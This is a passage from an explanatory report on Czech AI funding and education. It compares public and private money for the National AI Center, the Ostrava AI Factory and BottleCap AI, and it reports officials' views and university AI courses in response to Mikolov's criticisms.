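Funding has grown since then. The National Artificial Intelligence Center, coordinated by Mikolov's former institute, CIIRC, opened in April 2026. Technický týdeník reported that it had 36 partners, including six universities and 25 companies, and that it was one of four applicants, out of 19, to win funding from the state's Technology Agency. Large and medium-sized companies take part without a subsidy. The Czech AI Factory in Ostrava followed in June. According to prg.ai's *newsletter #55*, its centrepiece is KarolAIna, a supercomputer with 340 AI chips for researchers, public bodies and smaller companies.

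Czech public money for AI comes from several agencies and from Brussels, so single projects give a better idea of its size than any total:

| Project | Amount in CZK | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Czech AI Factory | about 1 billion | Half the Czech state, half the EU |
| National Artificial Intelligence Center | over 500 million | Almost 400 million from the Technology Agency, much of the rest from industry |
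| BottleCap AI's seed round | about 160 million ($7.5 million) | Private investors |
| CTU's new fund for interdisciplinary research | 24 million (€1 million) | Private donors |
| Average GACR project, 1993–2023 | about 3.5 million | Czech state |

The Czech state is therefore putting about CZK 900 million into the first two projects. "Almost non-existent" no longer describes public funding of AI, and it was already an exaggeration in 2023 unless Mikolov meant money set aside for AI. But a researcher with Mikolov's reputation could raise more from investors in one round than he could expect from years of grant applications. BottleCap AI's first big investment equals about 40% of what the Technology Agency is giving a centre with 36 partners, and would pay for about 45 average GACR projects.

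The new center is in line with Mikolov's call for closer links between universities and industry and for more research that ends up in products, but it does little for the work he came home to do. Its plans include digital twins (computer copies of machines or processes) and software agents for particular companies, and its head, Přemysl Šůcha, wants results that people use in practice. An open-ended search for new behaviour in mazes would not fit easily with these aims. Mikolov told CIIRC in 2020 that basic research needs further support, while a commercially successful result does not.

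KarolAIna gives Czech researchers more computing power, which should be enough to train small models or improve existing ones, as BottleCap AI does. It won't close the gap with American companies that use hundreds of thousands of chips. Novinky.cz's *Závod o nejvýkonnější AI přeje gigantům. Šanci dává menším firmám i čeština* similarly argued in November 2026 that the rising cost of the most powerful models favours the giants, but that smaller companies can succeed with cheaper models for particular tasks or local languages. The Czech Republic is also bidding for a much larger "gigafactory", whose capacity it has agreed to share with Slovakia, according to prg.ai's *newsletter #61*.

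Officials now sound more confident than Mikolov did. Pěchouček, now rector of CTU, said at the center's launch that the country had cutting-edge AI science and could set trends rather than just catch up. In the interview, which CTU (2026) republished from Czech Television, he pointed out that CTU had founded a center for autonomous agents in 2000 and that the Czech linguist Jan Hajič leads a European language-model project with over 20 institutions. Kučerová wrote warmly about the Ostrava factory in June 2026, mainly because institutions from Ostrava, Brno and Prague were working together.

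This contradicts Mikolov less than it seems to, since he always praised Czech researchers and complained about their funding. CTU (2026) reports that Pěchouček wants to take the university from around 189th place among the world's technical universities into the top hundred within four years, so he too acknowledges a gap. Vaněk, the former head of Blindspot Solutions and now CTU's chief AI officer, told CTU (2026) that the university's best AI laboratories were among the top in the world, but that it lacked sufficient access to powerful models and the money to run them. He warned that without these the university would "cease to be relevant".

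In November 2025, Czech research universities warned the incoming government that growing bureaucracy threatened their autonomy (Brno University of Technology, 2025).

### Teaching AI, and teaching with it

Mikolov told The Recursive that Czech technical universities were very good but too rigid for a subject that changes as quickly as AI. He supervised students who had attended only one basic lecture on natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language) in five years of study, even though start-ups and large companies were looking for this expertise. He proposed a quick programme that would teach AI "and nothing else".

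Some of what Mikolov asked for already existed. CTU and Charles University run a joint AI course, prg.ai Minor, whose seventh group of students started in 2025, according to prg.ai's *newsletter #53*, so it was running when he complained. A full English-language master's programme won accreditation in time for applications in spring 2025. prg.ai's *newsletter #50* describes it as interdisciplinary, with an emphasis on ethics and safety, so it is broader than what he had asked for.

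The broader course may be the better choice. Pěchouček said in April 2026 that science and technology graduates were struggling to find work in the United States, which he took as a first sign of AI changing the labour market. A narrow course built around what companies want this year could leave its students in the same position. Mikolov's point about rigidity is better supported. Vaněk agrees that universities can't get new curricula accredited quickly, but he says teachers can change the assignments within existing courses.

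In The Recursive, Mikolov talked about training specialists and didn't discuss how ChatGPT affects homework. Vaněk has dealt with that problem at CTU, where teachers receive bachelor's and master's theses full of incoherent AI-written text and don't know what to do with them. He thinks students must still learn to think, which "hurts and it takes effort", and that AI can help if it criticises their work instead of writing it. His example is Research Coach, a program by Kordík, Mikolov's partner in the 2022 iDNES interview. It gives master's students quick feedback on their scientific articles, some of which are good enough for well-known conferences.

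Others want AI education to start earlier. Jiří Materna, a machine-learning specialist who spent a week in July 2022 teaching twenty secondary-school students, told Vykydalová (2022, *Jiří Materna*) that the country could become a "hatchery of AI experts" if it began their education early. By early 2025 the Czech platform AI dětem ("AI for children") had published a curriculum on how AI works and the ethical questions it raises, according to prg.ai's *newsletter #49*. Early teaching would add to the talent Mikolov says the country already has, but it would not pay those people to stay in research.
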